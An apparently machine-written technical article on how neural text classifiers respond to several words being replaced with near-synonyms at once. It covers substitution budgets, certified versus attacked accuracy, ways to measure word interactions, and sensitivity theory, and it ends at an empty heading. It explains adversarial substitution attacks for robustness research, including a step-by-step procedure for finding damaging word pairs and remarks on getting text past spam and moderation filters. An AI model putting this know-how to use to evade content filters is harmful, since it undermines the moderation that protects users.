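# Robustness of Neural Text Classifiers to Simultaneous Multi-Word Substitutions

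## Text classifiers and the replacement of several words at once

A text classifier is a program that assigns a text to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review, or "spam" or "legitimate" for an e-mail. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which learn the task from labelled examples. These networks can be sensitive to changes in wording that a reader would hardly notice. A network may assign the same class when any single word is replaced with a near-synonym, but a different class after a joint substitution, which replaces two or more words at once.

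*Efficient Combinatorial Optimization for Word-level Adversarial Textual Attack* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2021) uses the sentence "I love this movie", with "like" as a substitute for "love" and "film" for "movie". The numbers below are invented and show how far the class "positive" leads the class "negative". The label changes when the lead falls below zero.

| Text | Lead of "positive" | Label |
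|---|---|---|
| I love this movie | 2.0 | positive |
| I like this movie | 0.9 | positive |
| I love this film | 1.5 | positive |
| I like this film | −0.3 | negative |

Replacing "like" alone lowers the score by 1.1, and replacing "film" alone lowers it by 0.5. If the two effects were additive, replacing both words would lower the score by 1.6 and the label would not change. The actual drop is 2.3, and the additional 0.7 is the interaction, which is the part of the joint effect beyond the sum of the separate effects. A label can also change without any interaction, as it would have here if replacing "film" alone had lowered the score by 1.0.

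Word replacements also interact in real networks. Liu and colleagues examined BERT, a widely used language network, after training it on film reviews. One replacement raised the probability of "negative" by 2.92 millionths when made alone, and by 4.77 millionths when another word had already been replaced with "cinema". The second effect is over one and a half times the first, though both are far too small to change a label.

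The problem matters wherever someone gains by getting a text past a filter, as with spam, fraud and the moderation of online comments. The sender does not need access to the filter. *Cyberbullying Classifiers are Sensitive to Model-Agnostic Perturbations* (2022) describes a method that uses a substitute classifier to pick the words to replace. Detectors of AI-generated text face the same kind of rewording. It can also affect large language models used as classifiers. *CluCERT* (2025) gives an example in which a minimal synonym replacement reverses such a model's judgement of sentiment.

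### From words to a label

A neural network computes with numbers, so it first turns each word into a vector, a list of typically a few hundred numbers. Replacing a word therefore means replacing its vector. One method for learning these vectors, described in lecture slides from the University of Maryland, collects pairs of words that occur together in a large body of text and pairs that do not. It trains a small classifier to tell the two kinds of pair apart, slowly adjusting all the vectors, then discards the classifier and keeps the vectors. Words with similar surroundings end up with vectors that are close together. Smaller classifiers often start from GloVe, a published collection of word vectors whose common version has 300 numbers per word.

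Further layers combine the vectors and compute a score for each class. The label is the class with the highest score. Write s(c, x) for the score of class c on text x, and y for the correct class. The margin is

m(x) = s(y, x) − the largest s(c, x) among the other classes c.

A positive margin means the answer is correct, and its size is how much a change of wording can reduce it before the answer becomes wrong. The leads in the table above are margins. Classifiers combine words in different ways, which determines where interactions can arise.

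The simplest text classifier design averages the word vectors. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) pass this average through a small two-layer network to compute the score. Word order does not affect the score, and because an average is a scaled sum, the effects of two replaced words can interact only in the layers after it.

A convolutional network (CNN) slides a set of filters along the text. Each filter responds to a short run of neighbouring words. *S-GBT* (Bouri, Erradi and Saoud, 2026) uses networks with runs of three to five words. A pooling step then keeps each filter's strongest response anywhere in the text. Replacements in the same run jointly change a filter's response to that run, while the effects of distant replacements combine only at the pooling step or later.

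A long short-term memory network (LSTM) reads the words in order and updates a memory at each one. It uses gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 computed from the current word and the network's previous state. The gates set how much of the old memory to keep and how much new content to add. Because the gates multiply the memory, replacing one word can change what the memory retains from all the words before it. A bidirectional LSTM (BiLSTM) runs two LSTMs, one from each end of the text.

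Transformers, which include BERT and today's large language models, recompute each word's vector as a weighted average of its own vector and those of other words. The weights come from comparing the vectors in pairs and sum to one, so replacing one word also changes the weights of others. The common version of BERT repeats this operation in 12 layers.

### Substitution sets, budgets and the number of candidates

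Let x be a text of W words, with wᵢ the word at position i. The substitution set S(wᵢ) contains the alternatives allowed for that word, and it may be empty. The budget k is the largest number of words an attacker may replace in one text. An allowed text x′ has either the original word or a member of S(wᵢ) at every position i, and differs from x in at most k positions. A joint substitution produces an allowed text that differs from x in at least two positions. The classifier is robust at x for budget k if m(x′) > 0 for every allowed text x′, including x itself. This definition of robustness follows *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2022).

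Studies differ in their budget k, the number of words an attacker may change. *Single Word Change is All You Need* (2024) restricts the attacker to one word (k = 1). Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, let every word change at once (k = W).

The definition must also specify whether a word's alternatives are derived from the original text or from the partly changed one. An earlier attack recomputed the alternatives after each replacement, so one replacement could permit or forbid another, and the same word could change several times and drift from its original meaning. Jia and colleagues instead derive all alternatives from the original text and allow each word to change only once. This rule clearly defines the set of allowed texts, which is necessary for any proof about all of them.

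If each of W words has T alternatives, every position offers T + 1 choices, counting the original word. The number of changed texts is therefore (T + 1)^W − 1, the formula in *Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020). A 20-word review with 8 alternatives for each word has 9²⁰ − 1 changed versions, about 1.2 × 10¹⁹. A budget of at most k replaced words greatly reduces this number. The total is then the sum, for j from 1 to k, of the number of ways to choose j positions multiplied by T^j. The same review has 160 changed versions for k = 1, 12,320 for k = 2 and about 20 million for k = 4.

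In real texts, some words have more possible substitutes than others, so the number of versions of a text is the product of the number of choices at each position. For IMDB, a standard collection of film reviews often hundreds of words long, the totals are too large for any computer to check every version. Jia and colleagues report a median of 10³¹ possible versions per review and a maximum of 10²⁷¹. Dong, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions*, put the average at 6¹⁰⁸, or about 10⁸⁴.

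A complete check is possible when texts are short and only a few words may be replaced. Yang and colleagues tried every allowed replacement on BERT for 200 texts from MR, a collection of one-sentence film reviews averaging 20 words. BERT withstood every replacement of one word on 80% of the texts. This share fell to 60% for up to two words, 43.5% for up to three and 32.5% for up to four. On almost half of the reviews, BERT therefore withstood every single-word replacement but failed on some combination of two to four. A BiLSTM did worse throughout, with its share falling from 64% for one word to 22% for up to four.

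The check's running time grows quickly. When it found no damaging combination, it took about 46 seconds per short review with BERT at k = 4, and nearly two hours per IMDB review at k = 3.

### Where the alternatives come from

Most studies build a word's substitution set from its nearest neighbours among word vectors, commonly the 8 nearest within a distance of 0.5. Roth, Gao and colleagues (2021) point out in their survey, *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing*, that plain vectors can place antonyms such as "fast" and "slow" close together because they occur in similar contexts. Counter-fitting reduces this problem by adjusting trained vectors so that synonyms move together and merely related words move apart.

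Jia and colleagues take each word's 8 neighbours from a counter-fitted space. When testing, they also drop any substitute that a language model finds much less probable in the surrounding text. Bouri and colleagues report the setting of 8 neighbours within a distance of 0.5 for GloVe vectors and don't mention counter-fitting, so the objection that neighbours may be antonyms applies to that setting.

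Attackers can also take replacement words from dictionaries. WordNet, a lexical database of English, groups words into sets of synonyms. HowNet describes words by sememes, small units of meaning, and an attacker can swap words that share them. Neither resource shows which sense of a word a text uses, so the replacement may suit a different sense. Researchers therefore often filter the candidates. Yang and colleagues, for example, start from HowNet and keep the five candidates whose vectors are most similar to the original word's.

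A program can also find replacements that fit the context by hiding a word and taking the words that a language model rates most probable for the gap. According to Roth and colleagues, these replacements read better than the other kinds and seldom include conspicuously rare words, but the program has to run a large model again for each text. A word that fits the gap may also mean the opposite of the original. *HotFlip* (2017) uses the example of replacing "good" with "bad" in "this was a good movie" to show why word replacement needs limits on meaning, because the swap changes the correct label.

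Filters do not remove every invalid replacement. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022) reports that some types are hard to detect from the similarity between word vectors. Such errors can accumulate as more words change, and a looser substitution set also makes attacks succeed more often. A robustness figure therefore means little unless the reader knows which substitutions were allowed.

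Giving all near-synonyms the same vector would prevent any replacement from having an effect, but it would also merge words with opposite meanings, because near-synonyms form chains. When Jia and colleagues linked each word in a vocabulary of 50,000 to its neighbours, to their neighbours, and so on, a single group contained 19,122 words, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". Of the remaining words, 24,389 had no neighbours. Dong and colleagues tested such grouping on IMDB and found that accuracy was 71.3% with or without an attack, whereas a normally trained LSTM reached 88.5% on unchanged reviews.

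### Average, worst case and proof

"Is this classifier robust to joint substitutions?" can mean three things, and the answers can differ widely for the same classifier.

Replacing words at random measures the average effect of substitution, which is what matters for ordinary variation in wording, where nobody is trying to cause an error. *Role-Aware Artificial Intelligence Across Augmentation and Automation in Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2026) tests a detector of AI-generated text this way, replacing a growing share of words with random WordNet synonyms. The detector's accuracy falls gradually as more words are replaced.

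When an adversary chooses the replacements, robustness depends on the worst combination, which Yang and colleagues show can be far more damaging than the average one. Their search program found a label-changing combination for 89.9% of 1,000 IMDB reviews that BERT had classified correctly, replacing only about 4.5 words on average. They also drew 5,000 random combinations for each of 1,000 reviews, allowing up to a quarter of the words to change. For 90.66% of the reviews, BERT kept the correct label under an estimated share of more than 90% of combinations. Damaging combinations exist for most reviews, but they are rare among all possible combinations, so random testing can easily miss them.

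If a search finds no combination of substitutions that changes the classifier's prediction, one may still exist that the search missed. A certificate is a calculation that covers every allowed text without testing each one, for example by computing limits that the scores cannot cross. Some certificates are statistical and have a small, stated probability of error.

The last two questions lead to two measures. Accuracy under attack is the share of tested texts that the classifier still gets right after a particular attack. Certified accuracy is the share for which a certificate shows that the answer is right for every allowed substitution. The quantity of real interest, true robust accuracy, is the share of texts on which the classifier is in fact right for every allowed substitution, and it lies between them:

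certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack.

Accuracy under attack is an upper bound on robust accuracy because every error an attack finds is real, but the attack may miss others. Certified accuracy is a lower bound because every text with a valid certificate is safe. A text without one may also be safe, since the limits used in the calculation are often wider than necessary.

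Jia and colleagues used both an attack and certificates to measure the robustness of a CNN on 1,000 IMDB reviews. Their attack was a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and recombines a population of changed texts. They computed the certificates with interval bound propagation (IBP), which passes a lower and an upper limit for each value through the network.

| Training of the CNN | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
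|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.1% | 7.9% |
| With randomly changed reviews added | 0.3% | 35.2% |
| With IBP limits as part of the training goal | 74.2% | 75.0% |

For the CNN in the last row, the two measures determine the true value to within one percentage point. For the middle row, the true value may lie anywhere between 0.3% and 35.2%, and narrowing that range would require a stronger attack or a tighter certificate.

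The inequality holds only if both measures refer to the same classifier, texts, budget and substitution sets. Published figures do not always allow this comparison. Bouri and colleagues test their classifiers with three attacks that draw on different sources: WordNet, counter-fitted vectors and HowNet. They also compute accuracy under attack only over texts that the classifier got right beforehand, so the figure can exceed the accuracy on unchanged texts. For a CNN that sorts Yahoo! Answers questions by topic, they report 63.3% on unchanged texts and 90.7% under attack. Over all texts, accuracy under attack is roughly 57%. In their introduction, they call the 90.7% "certified robust accuracy", but it comes from an attack with HowNet replacements, so it is an upper estimate.

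## Measuring whether replaced words interact

Yang and colleagues found many short reviews that BERT still classified correctly after any one word was replaced, but misclassified after some combination of replacements. For a given pair of replacements, four runs of the classifier are enough to tell whether the failure came from an interaction or from the two separate effects adding up.

### From two replacements to many

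Take a text and two fixed replacements at different positions. Run the classifier on the text with neither replacement, with each one alone and with both. If f is the margin, the interaction is

I = f(both) − f(first) − f(second) + f(neither).

Suppose the unchanged text has a margin of 2.0, the first replacement alone lowers it to 1.2, and the second alone lowers it to 1.3. If the two losses simply added, the joint margin would be 0.5 and the classifier would still answer correctly. If the observed joint margin is −0.2, the classifier answers incorrectly, and the interaction is −0.2 − 1.2 − 1.3 + 2.0 = −0.7.

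A negative interaction means that the two replacements do more damage together than their separate effects add up to, and a positive one means that they do less. The interaction also measures how much the first replacement changes the effect of the second, which lowers the output by 0.7 in the original text but by 1.4 after the first. In *How does this interaction affect me?*, Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020) picture the four texts as the corners of a rectangle, with the output as the height above each corner. The interaction is zero exactly when a single plane passes through the points at all four heights.

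For a larger group T, write f(S) for the margin after making exactly the replacements in S. The principle of inclusion and exclusion then gives the part of the joint effect that no smaller group accounts for:

I(T) = the sum, over all subsets S of T, of (−1)^(|T| − |S|) × f(S),

where |S| is the number of replacements in S. For one replacement this is its separate effect, and for two it is the formula above. Adding up I(T) over every non-empty subset of k replacements gives exactly their joint effect. The sum contains k single effects and 2^k − 1 − k interactions. That makes one interaction for k = 2, 11 for k = 4 and 1,013 for k = 10, of which 45 involve pairs, 120 involve triples and 848 involve larger groups.

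The example can be extended with a third replacement that lowers the margin by 0.4 on its own and has no pairwise interaction with either of the others. The single effects and the one pairwise interaction predict a margin of −0.6 for all three replacements together. If the observed margin is −0.9, the three-way interaction is the difference, −0.3. The interaction between the first two replacements is then −0.7 when the third word is unchanged and −1.0 when it is replaced.

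High-order interactions are hard to measure accurately because a ten-way interaction combines 1,024 margins, whose small errors can accumulate. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for finding interactions in long texts that instead estimates a different set of terms, which does not amplify errors, and derives the I(T) from them.

### Margins and probabilities

The measured interaction depends on whether the output is a margin or a probability. For example, the margin might be 2.0 for the original text, 1.2 and 1.3 after the single replacements, and 0.5 after both. These margins are additive, so the interaction is zero. A two-class network converts a margin m into a probability with the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−m)), which gives 0.881, 0.769, 0.786 and 0.622. For these probabilities, the same formula gives an interaction of about −0.05, because the sigmoid is curved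 and the same loss of margin lowers the probability more as the margin approaches zero.

In the BERT example from Liu and colleagues, one replacement had 1.63 times its usual effect after another word had become "cinema". They measured the effect on the probability of "negative", which was probably tiny, since it changed by only a few millionths. A tiny probability is roughly e^(−m), where m is the margin, so lowering m by a fixed amount multiplies the probability by a fixed factor. If "cinema" lowered the margin by 0.49, that alone would multiply the next replacement's effect on the probability by 1.63. The example is therefore compatible with the two replacements having perfectly additive effects on the margin.

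With three or more classes, the margin can also create an interaction because it always uses the highest rival score. Suppose the correct class scores 3 and two rivals score 1 each. One replacement raises the first rival to 2, and another raises the second rival to 2. Each replacement alone lowers the margin from 2 to 1. Together they also lower it to 1, not to 0 as they would if their effects on the margin added up, so the interaction is +1 even though every class score is additive. Comparing the correct class with one fixed rival at a time avoids this, but the margin still determines the label, so both measures are worth recording.

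### What second derivatives capture

Derivatives offer a cheaper estimate, because one calculation can cover many pairs. Let δᵢ be the change in the word vector at position i. A Taylor expansion writes the change in f as

Σᵢ gᵢ′δᵢ + ½ Σᵢ δᵢ′Hᵢᵢδᵢ + Σ_{i<j} δᵢ′Hᵢⱼδⱼ + remainder.

Here gᵢ is the gradient with respect to the vector at position i, and Hᵢⱼ is the block of second derivatives that links positions i and j. The prime marks a transposed vector, so each product is a single number. The first sum contains the linear effects. The second contains the within-word curvature, which makes the effect of a replacement nonlinear even when no other word changes. Both sums cancel in the four-margin formula, leaving the cross term δᵢ′Hᵢⱼδⱼ and the third-order and higher terms that involve both words.

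Large second derivatives therefore do not prove that words interact, since each may involve only one word. The second-order bound of Bouri and colleagues, for instance, adds together the derivatives that involve one word and those that involve two.

In the sigmoid example, the cross term is close to the true interaction. The second derivative of the sigmoid at 2.0 is about −0.080, so the cross term is −0.080 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about −0.045, and the true interaction is −0.051. If each replacement instead lowers the sigmoid's input by 2.0, the cross term is −0.32, but the true interaction is exactly zero. The probability is 0.881 with neither word replaced, 0.5 with either one replaced, and 0.119 with both replaced.

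Word replacements often fall into this second situation. A word vector has to jump to the vector of another word, so its change can't be arbitrarily small, and the second derivatives may change completely along the way. They can even be zero at every text while an interaction exists. For example, many networks use the ReLU function, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. If u and v can each be 0 or 1, ReLU(u + v − 1.5) equals 0.5 when both are 1 and 0 otherwise. The interaction is 0.5, but the second derivatives are zero at all four points. *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models* (2023) warns that smooth networks have a similar problem where their output levels off.

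*Explaining Explanations* (Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee, 2020) addresses both problems with Integrated Hessians. This method replaces ReLU with a smooth approximation and averages the second derivatives along a path from a neutral baseline input to the text. The resulting values still differ from I. For f = u × v, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1), the interaction I is 1. Integrated Hessians assigns ¼ to u acting through v, ¼ to v acting through u and ¼ to each variable on its own, so only half of the interaction is attributed to the pair.

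### Where interactions arise in a network

A linear bag-of-words model gives each word a fixed score for each class and adds up the scores. Replacing a word therefore changes the difference between two class scores by the same amount, regardless of which other words are replaced. With two classes, this difference is the margin, so every interaction in the margin is zero.

A CNN filter computes a weighted sum over a short run of words, which is additive. The function applied to that sum, often ReLU, creates interactions between words in the same run, and max-pooling creates interactions between words that are far apart. Suppose a filter responds with 1.0 to one phrase, 0.9 to another and at most 0.2 elsewhere. Weakening the first response to 0.2 lowers the pooled value by only 0.1, because the second phrase still produces 0.9. Weakening only the second response to 0.2 changes nothing. Weakening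 both lowers the pooled value by 0.8, so the two replacements have an interaction of −0.7 even though the second has no effect alone.

In an LSTM, interactions arise because the forget gate, which sets how much of the old memory to keep, multiplies that memory. Suppose an earlier replacement lowers a memory value from 1.0 to 0.6, and a replacement at the current word lowers the forget gate from 0.9 to 0.5. The retained memory is 0.9 with no replacements, 0.54 with only the earlier one, 0.5 with only the current one, and 0.3 with both. The interaction is +0.16, the product of the two changes of −0.4. The output gate then multiplies the result, which adds further interactions.

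Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024) prove in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* that, apart from trivial cases, a one-layer transformer cannot reproduce an additive score on texts of every length. They consider a text that repeats one word. An additive score would grow with each copy, but attention takes a weighted average, so its output is the same for two copies as for twenty. The proof leaves out information about word position and compares texts of different lengths. Replacing words keeps the length fixed, and at a fixed length an average with fixed, equal weights would be additive.

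Replacements can interact when the new words change the attention weights as well as the values. Suppose two words have raw attention weights of 1 each and the rest of the text has 2, all with the value +1. Each replacement has the value −1 and a raw weight of 2. After dividing by the total weight, the output falls from 1 to 0.2 with either replacement alone and to −0.33 with both. Subtracting the two separate losses from 1 would give −0.6, so the interaction is +0.27. It arises because each replacement adds to the total weight and so reduces the other's share.

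Layers after the first receive vectors that already mix several words, so any two positions can interact, though nearby words tend to interact more. *Using Shapley interactions to understand how models use structure* (2024) reports that the average interaction between two tokens (words or parts of words) in BERT and GPT-2 falls steadily with the distance between them. The measurements used probabilities from models that were predicting words rather than classifying texts.

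### Published measurements

Janizek and colleagues applied Integrated Hessians to two sentiment classifiers, a CNN and DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT). For "this movie was not bad", DistilBERT predicted "positive" with 98.2% confidence, and "not" and "bad" had a positive interaction. The CNN predicted "negative" with 97.6% confidence and showed mostly negative interactions, such as the one between "movie" and "bad".

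In another of their examples, several negative adjectives described the same noun and interacted positively, so each mattered less in the presence of the rest. Replacing all of them could therefore have a large effect even though replacing only one would have little. These examples are single sentences chosen as illustrations, so they show that such interactions occur but not how often.

Tsang and colleagues measured interactions in BERT by replacing words with an underscore and recording the score of one class. Computing the exact average interaction for one pair would require testing every combination of keeping and replacing the other words. They test only two, with the other words all intact and all blank, so covering every pair in a text of p words takes about p² runs. This shortcut assumes that mixtures of real words and blanks create no interactions of their own. That is plausible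 for a meaningless underscore but much less so for a near-synonym, which can interact with the words around it.

Kang and colleagues provide the most useful figures on the size of interactions. They took 160 film reviews, 20 in each of eight length groups, and masked random sets of words by replacing them with the marker for an unknown word. They then fitted simple formulas to DistilBERT's raw score for "positive" and tested them on 10,000 new random masks per review. The table gives the share of the variation in the score that each formula reproduced. SPEX selects a limited number of interactions, which can involve any number of words. It chooses masks so that each strong interaction leaves a recognisable pattern in the outputs, then decodes that pattern much as a receiver decodes a message from a noisy line.

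| Words in the review | Single effects | Up to pairs | Up to triples | SPEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8–15 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 16–31 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| 32–63 | 0.68 | 0.90 | not feasible | 0.93 |
| 64–127 | 0.66 | not feasible | not feasible | 0.87 |
| 256–511 | 0.62 | not feasible | not feasible | 0.76 |
| 1,024–2,047 | 0.59 | not feasible | not feasible | 0.71 |

In reviews of up to 31 words, single-word effects and interactions among two or three words explain nearly all the variation. In reviews of 64 words or more, single-word effects explain only 59% to 66%, and SPEX adds 12 to 21 percentage points with fewer than 120 terms on average. The unexplained variation could be weaker interactions or estimation error.

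These shares would probably be smaller for a handful of replacements, because a pairwise interaction matters only when both words change. A random mask that hides half of the words hides both words of a given pair a quarter of the time. With four random replacements in a 300-word review, a given pair changes together in only about one text in 7,500, although an attacker can choose to replace that pair.

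Interactions can also involve more than two words. GPT-4o mini, a 2024 language model, answered wrongly 92.1% of the time when Kang and colleagues gave it a harmless variant of the trolley problem. SPEX found that an interaction among four words, "pulling", "lever" and both occurrences of "trolley", pushed the model towards the wrong answer.

In these experiments, SPEX needed about 35,000 runs for a review of 300 words. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) trained a set of small decision trees to imitate the classifier on masked texts, then read the interactions from the trees. They report equally accurate results with about a tenth of the runs. Around 200 terms were enough for film reviews of 256 to 512 words.

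The saving relies on a regularity that Butler and colleagues found in these reviews. When a group of words had one of the strongest terms, so did, on average, more than 80% of the groups formed by dropping one of its words. A dangerous combination may still contain no smaller dangerous ones, because the terms are averages over texts in which about half of the other words are missing. For example, a classifier's margin might drop by 1 only when three particular words all change. Changing only one or two of them in the original text would have no effect. Averaged over random masks, however, removing any one of the words would appear to lower the margin by 0.25, because the other two are both missing a quarter of the time. All the smaller groups would have terms as strong as that of the triple.

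Two papers from May 2026 continue this work. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) again finds that only a small share of the possible interactions in large language models matter. It notes that exact calculation still takes exponential time in the worst case and suggests restricting it to a few important words. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) introduces ProxySHAP, which computes interactions directly from the decision trees and so skips a conversion step that can require a great deal of computation.

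### Hidden words and replaced words

None of these measurements of classifiers used near-synonyms. Integrated Hessians follows a path from a baseline, and the other methods hide words. Synonyms may well produce smaller interactions, because a good synonym keeps most of a word's meaning, while hiding the word removes it. Synonyms also produce more interactions. A pair of positions has one interaction when words are hidden, but 64 when each word has 8 alternatives, and these can differ in sign. Hiding words can therefore suggest which words interact, but it cannot be used to determine how far a particular joint substitution will move the margin.

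*Geometry matters* (Datta, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) ranked reviews by how sharply the output probabilities could change when the word vectors moved slightly. In reviews with a high value, changing one word to a synonym or changing a name could reverse the label. A CNN still classified one review with a very low value as negative after several simultaneous changes, such as "worst" to "best" and "poorly" to "brilliantly". The measure identifies fragile texts, but it does not separate interactions between replacements from the effects of single replacements. Separating them would require the margins after each replacement alone and after all of them together.

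### A practical procedure

The first step in measuring interactions between real replacements is to record the score of every class before the scores are converted to probabilities. For a language model that answers with one of two words, the difference between the two words' log probabilities serves the same purpose. Kang and colleagues used this difference for GPT-4o mini.

Next, run the original text and every single replacement. With 8 alternatives per word this takes 161 runs for a 20-word review and 2,401 for a 300-word review. Each pair then needs only one more run, since the other three margins are already available. The short review has 12,160 pairs of replacements, few enough to test them all. The long one has about 2.9 million, so a sample has to do:

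1. Take the ten most damaging replacements at different positions and test all 45 pairs among them.
2. Test the 299 pairs of neighbouring words, using the most damaging alternative for each word, because nearby words tend to interact more.
3. Test 300 pairs drawn at random from all positions and alternatives. The max-pooling example shows why this is needed: a replacement that does nothing alone can still be half of a damaging pair.

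Only the random pairs give a fair estimate of how common interactions are. If none of the 300 has an interaction above a chosen size, then with 95% confidence fewer than about 1% of all pairs do. In the long review, 1% is almost 29,000 pairs, so the sample could miss a rare but damaging interaction.

For larger groups, one can run the classifier on all 1,024 combinations of the ten most damaging replacements. This gives all 1,013 of their interactions exactly and brings the total for the long review to about 4,000 runs. If at most four words can be replaced at once, 386 of the combinations are enough.

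The final step is to compare each observed joint margin with the margin predicted by adding up the single-word effects. If both are negative, the separate losses were enough to change the label. If the predicted margin is positive but the observed one is negative, the interaction caused the error, and single-word tests would have missed it.

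## Average effects of changing many words

Testing chosen pairs of words shows how particular replacements affect a classifier's output on a text. Another approach is to replace words at random many times and measure how much the output varies. Its theory comes from the study of Boolean functions, which take a string of n bits, each +1 or −1, and return +1 or −1. Each bit can represent whether a word is original or replaced, and the output can represent the label.

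### Sensitivity and block sensitivity

The sensitivity of a function at a given input is the number of single-bit flips that change the output. Parity, which returns +1 if the input contains an even number of −1s and −1 otherwise, has the highest possible sensitivity. Every flip changes its output, so its sensitivity is n at every n-bit input. A majority vote is much less sensitive. With 21 bits, a single flip changes the output only if the vote is 11 to 10 and the flipped bit is one of the 11 in the majority.

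Block sensitivity is the largest number of non-overlapping groups of bits such that flipping all the bits in any one group changes the output. For example, a rule might call a 20-word text negative if at least two of its words are negative. In a text with no negative words, no single flip changes the output, so the sensitivity is 0. Flipping any two words does, and 20 words make ten separate pairs, so the block sensitivity is 10.

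The same rule is very sensitive at a text where one word is already negative, because flipping any of the other 19 changes the answer. *Induced subgraphs of hypercubes and a proof of the Sensitivity Conjecture* (Huang, 2019) proves that, in general, the largest block sensitivity at any input is at most the fourth power of the largest sensitivity at any input. This settled a question that had been open for almost thirty years.

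The two maxima may occur at different inputs, so a text can pass every single-word test and still have many damaging groups. The theorem also doesn't rule out a block sensitivity of 81 for a function whose sensitivity is at most 3 everywhere.

### Plausible refills

Hahn, Jurafsky and Futrell (2021), in *Sensitivity as a Complexity Measure for Sequence Classification Tasks*, extend these measures to language. A word has many possible replacements, most of which don't fit the surrounding text, so the extension weights each one by its probability in that context. For a group of positions P, the subset sensitivity is

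s(f, x, P) = the variance of f(X),

where X is a random plausible text that agrees with x everywhere outside P, and f is a score from −1 (certainly negative) to +1 (certainly positive). Block sensitivity is the highest total that any division of the text into groups can give:

bs(f, x) = the maximum of s(f, x, P₁) + … + s(f, x, Pₗ) over all partitions P₁, …, Pₗ of the positions.

A group contributes at most 1, which happens when half of its refills score +1 and half score −1. Dividing the text into single words gives the ordinary sensitivity, so block sensitivity is always at least as large.

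One example is the film review "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie". A language model proposed ten refills for "gorgeous", including "brilliant", "cute" and "stylish", and the classifier scored all ten versions +1, so the variance is zero. The other adjectives are positive, so the language model nearly always adds another positive one. Refilling the whole phrase removes that constraint, and the classifier labelled one result, "a farce of ideas squanders this movie", negative. The review has one sensitive group and a block sensitivity of 0.93.

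In "a painfully funny ode to bad behavior", the context allows refills with more varied sentiment. Refills for "funny" ranged from "bleak" (−1) to "honest" (+1), with a variance of 0.58. Replacing "behavior" with "movies" also made the review negative, as did rewriting the words around "funny" as "Not a funny story, just bad behavior". These three sensitive groups give the sentence a block sensitivity of 1.88.

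Changing a phrase can change a classifier's score even when changing any single word in it cannot, and this can happen even if the classifier has no interactions between words. Suppose a score is the average of two adjectives, each worth +1 or −1, and in plausible texts the two always have the same sign, positive half of the time. Refilling one adjective never changes the score, because the other determines its sign. Refilling both gives +1 or −1, with a variance of 1. The score is additive, so the interaction calculated from four outputs is zero. A gap between block sensitivity and ordinary sensitivity can therefore come from the language, the classifier or both.

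Refills also differ from the near-synonyms in a substitution set because they may reverse the meaning, in which case the label should change. Hahn and colleagues distinguish high sensitivity, where many plausible neighbouring texts have a different true label, from adversarial examples, which change the classifier's answer but not the true label. If a task has high block sensitivity, a perfect classifier for that task would have it too.

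### A bound for models that average local features

Some classifiers can't have high block sensitivity, however long the text. Hahn and colleagues consider models of the form

f(x) = h((1/n) Σᵢ gᵢ(x)),

where n is the number of words, each feature vector gᵢ depends on r neighbouring words, and h turns the average into a score. (They write k for r, which would clash with the budget.) Each feature vector has length at most C. The function h is L-Lipschitz, meaning that moving its input by some distance changes its output by at most L times that distance. Averaged word vectors have r = 1, and for a CNN with average pooling r is the filter width. The proof has four steps:

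1. Change the words in a group P, which contains |P| words. Each word appears in at most r features, so at most r|P| features change.
2. Each of these features moves by at most 2C. The average therefore moves by at most 2Cr|P|/n, and the score by at most 2LCr|P|/n.
3. The variance of a score is half the expected squared difference between two independent draws, so s(f, x, P) ≤ 2L²C²r²|P|²/n².
4. The groups in a partition don't overlap, so their sizes add up to n and the squares of their sizes add up to at most n². Summing over the groups gives bs(f, x) ≤ 2L²C²r².

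The sum in step 4 equals n² only if one group contains every word, which means rewriting the whole text. Capping group size makes the result more relevant to small budgets. If no group has more than q words, the squared group sizes add up to at most qn, and the bound becomes 2L²C²r²q/n. In a 300-word review, that is 1/300 of the original bound for single words and 4/300 for groups of four. Step 2 also shows that replacing any q words changes the score by at most 2LCrq/n, even in the worst case.

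Each group contributes at most 1, so the bound is uninformative when a large L or C pushes it above n. Both can be large in a trained network. The bound's assumed form also excludes LSTMs, transformers and CNNs with max-pooling. No bound of this kind holds for LSTMs, because they can compute parity. For transformers, Hahn and colleagues cite an earlier proof that sensitivity stays bounded as the input grows longer.

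Networks also tend to learn less sensitive functions than they could compute. Hahn and colleagues trained LSTMs on functions of 7, 10 and 15 bits. The LSTMs fitted low-sensitivity functions quickly but did little better than chance on high-sensitivity ones, even after 100,000 training steps. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022) found that transformers settle on functions of lower sensitivity than LSTMs do, and that sensitivity rises during training, including on sentiment data. Consistent with this, Rende, Gerace and colleagues found in *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers* (2024) that transformers trained on text stop improving on interactions among few tokens while they are still learning those among many.

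Newer theoretical work traces part of this tendency to the starting weights. In *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) prove that a transformer with random weights almost surely computes a function with many low-sensitivity inputs, once the inputs are long enough. Parity has no such inputs, and they prove that transformers can't learn it. The same holds for a function that copies the first bit, although its average sensitivity is only 1. This is indirect evidence about text classifiers, since a network with many low-sensitivity inputs may still be fragile on the input an attacker targets.

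### A survey of 15 tasks

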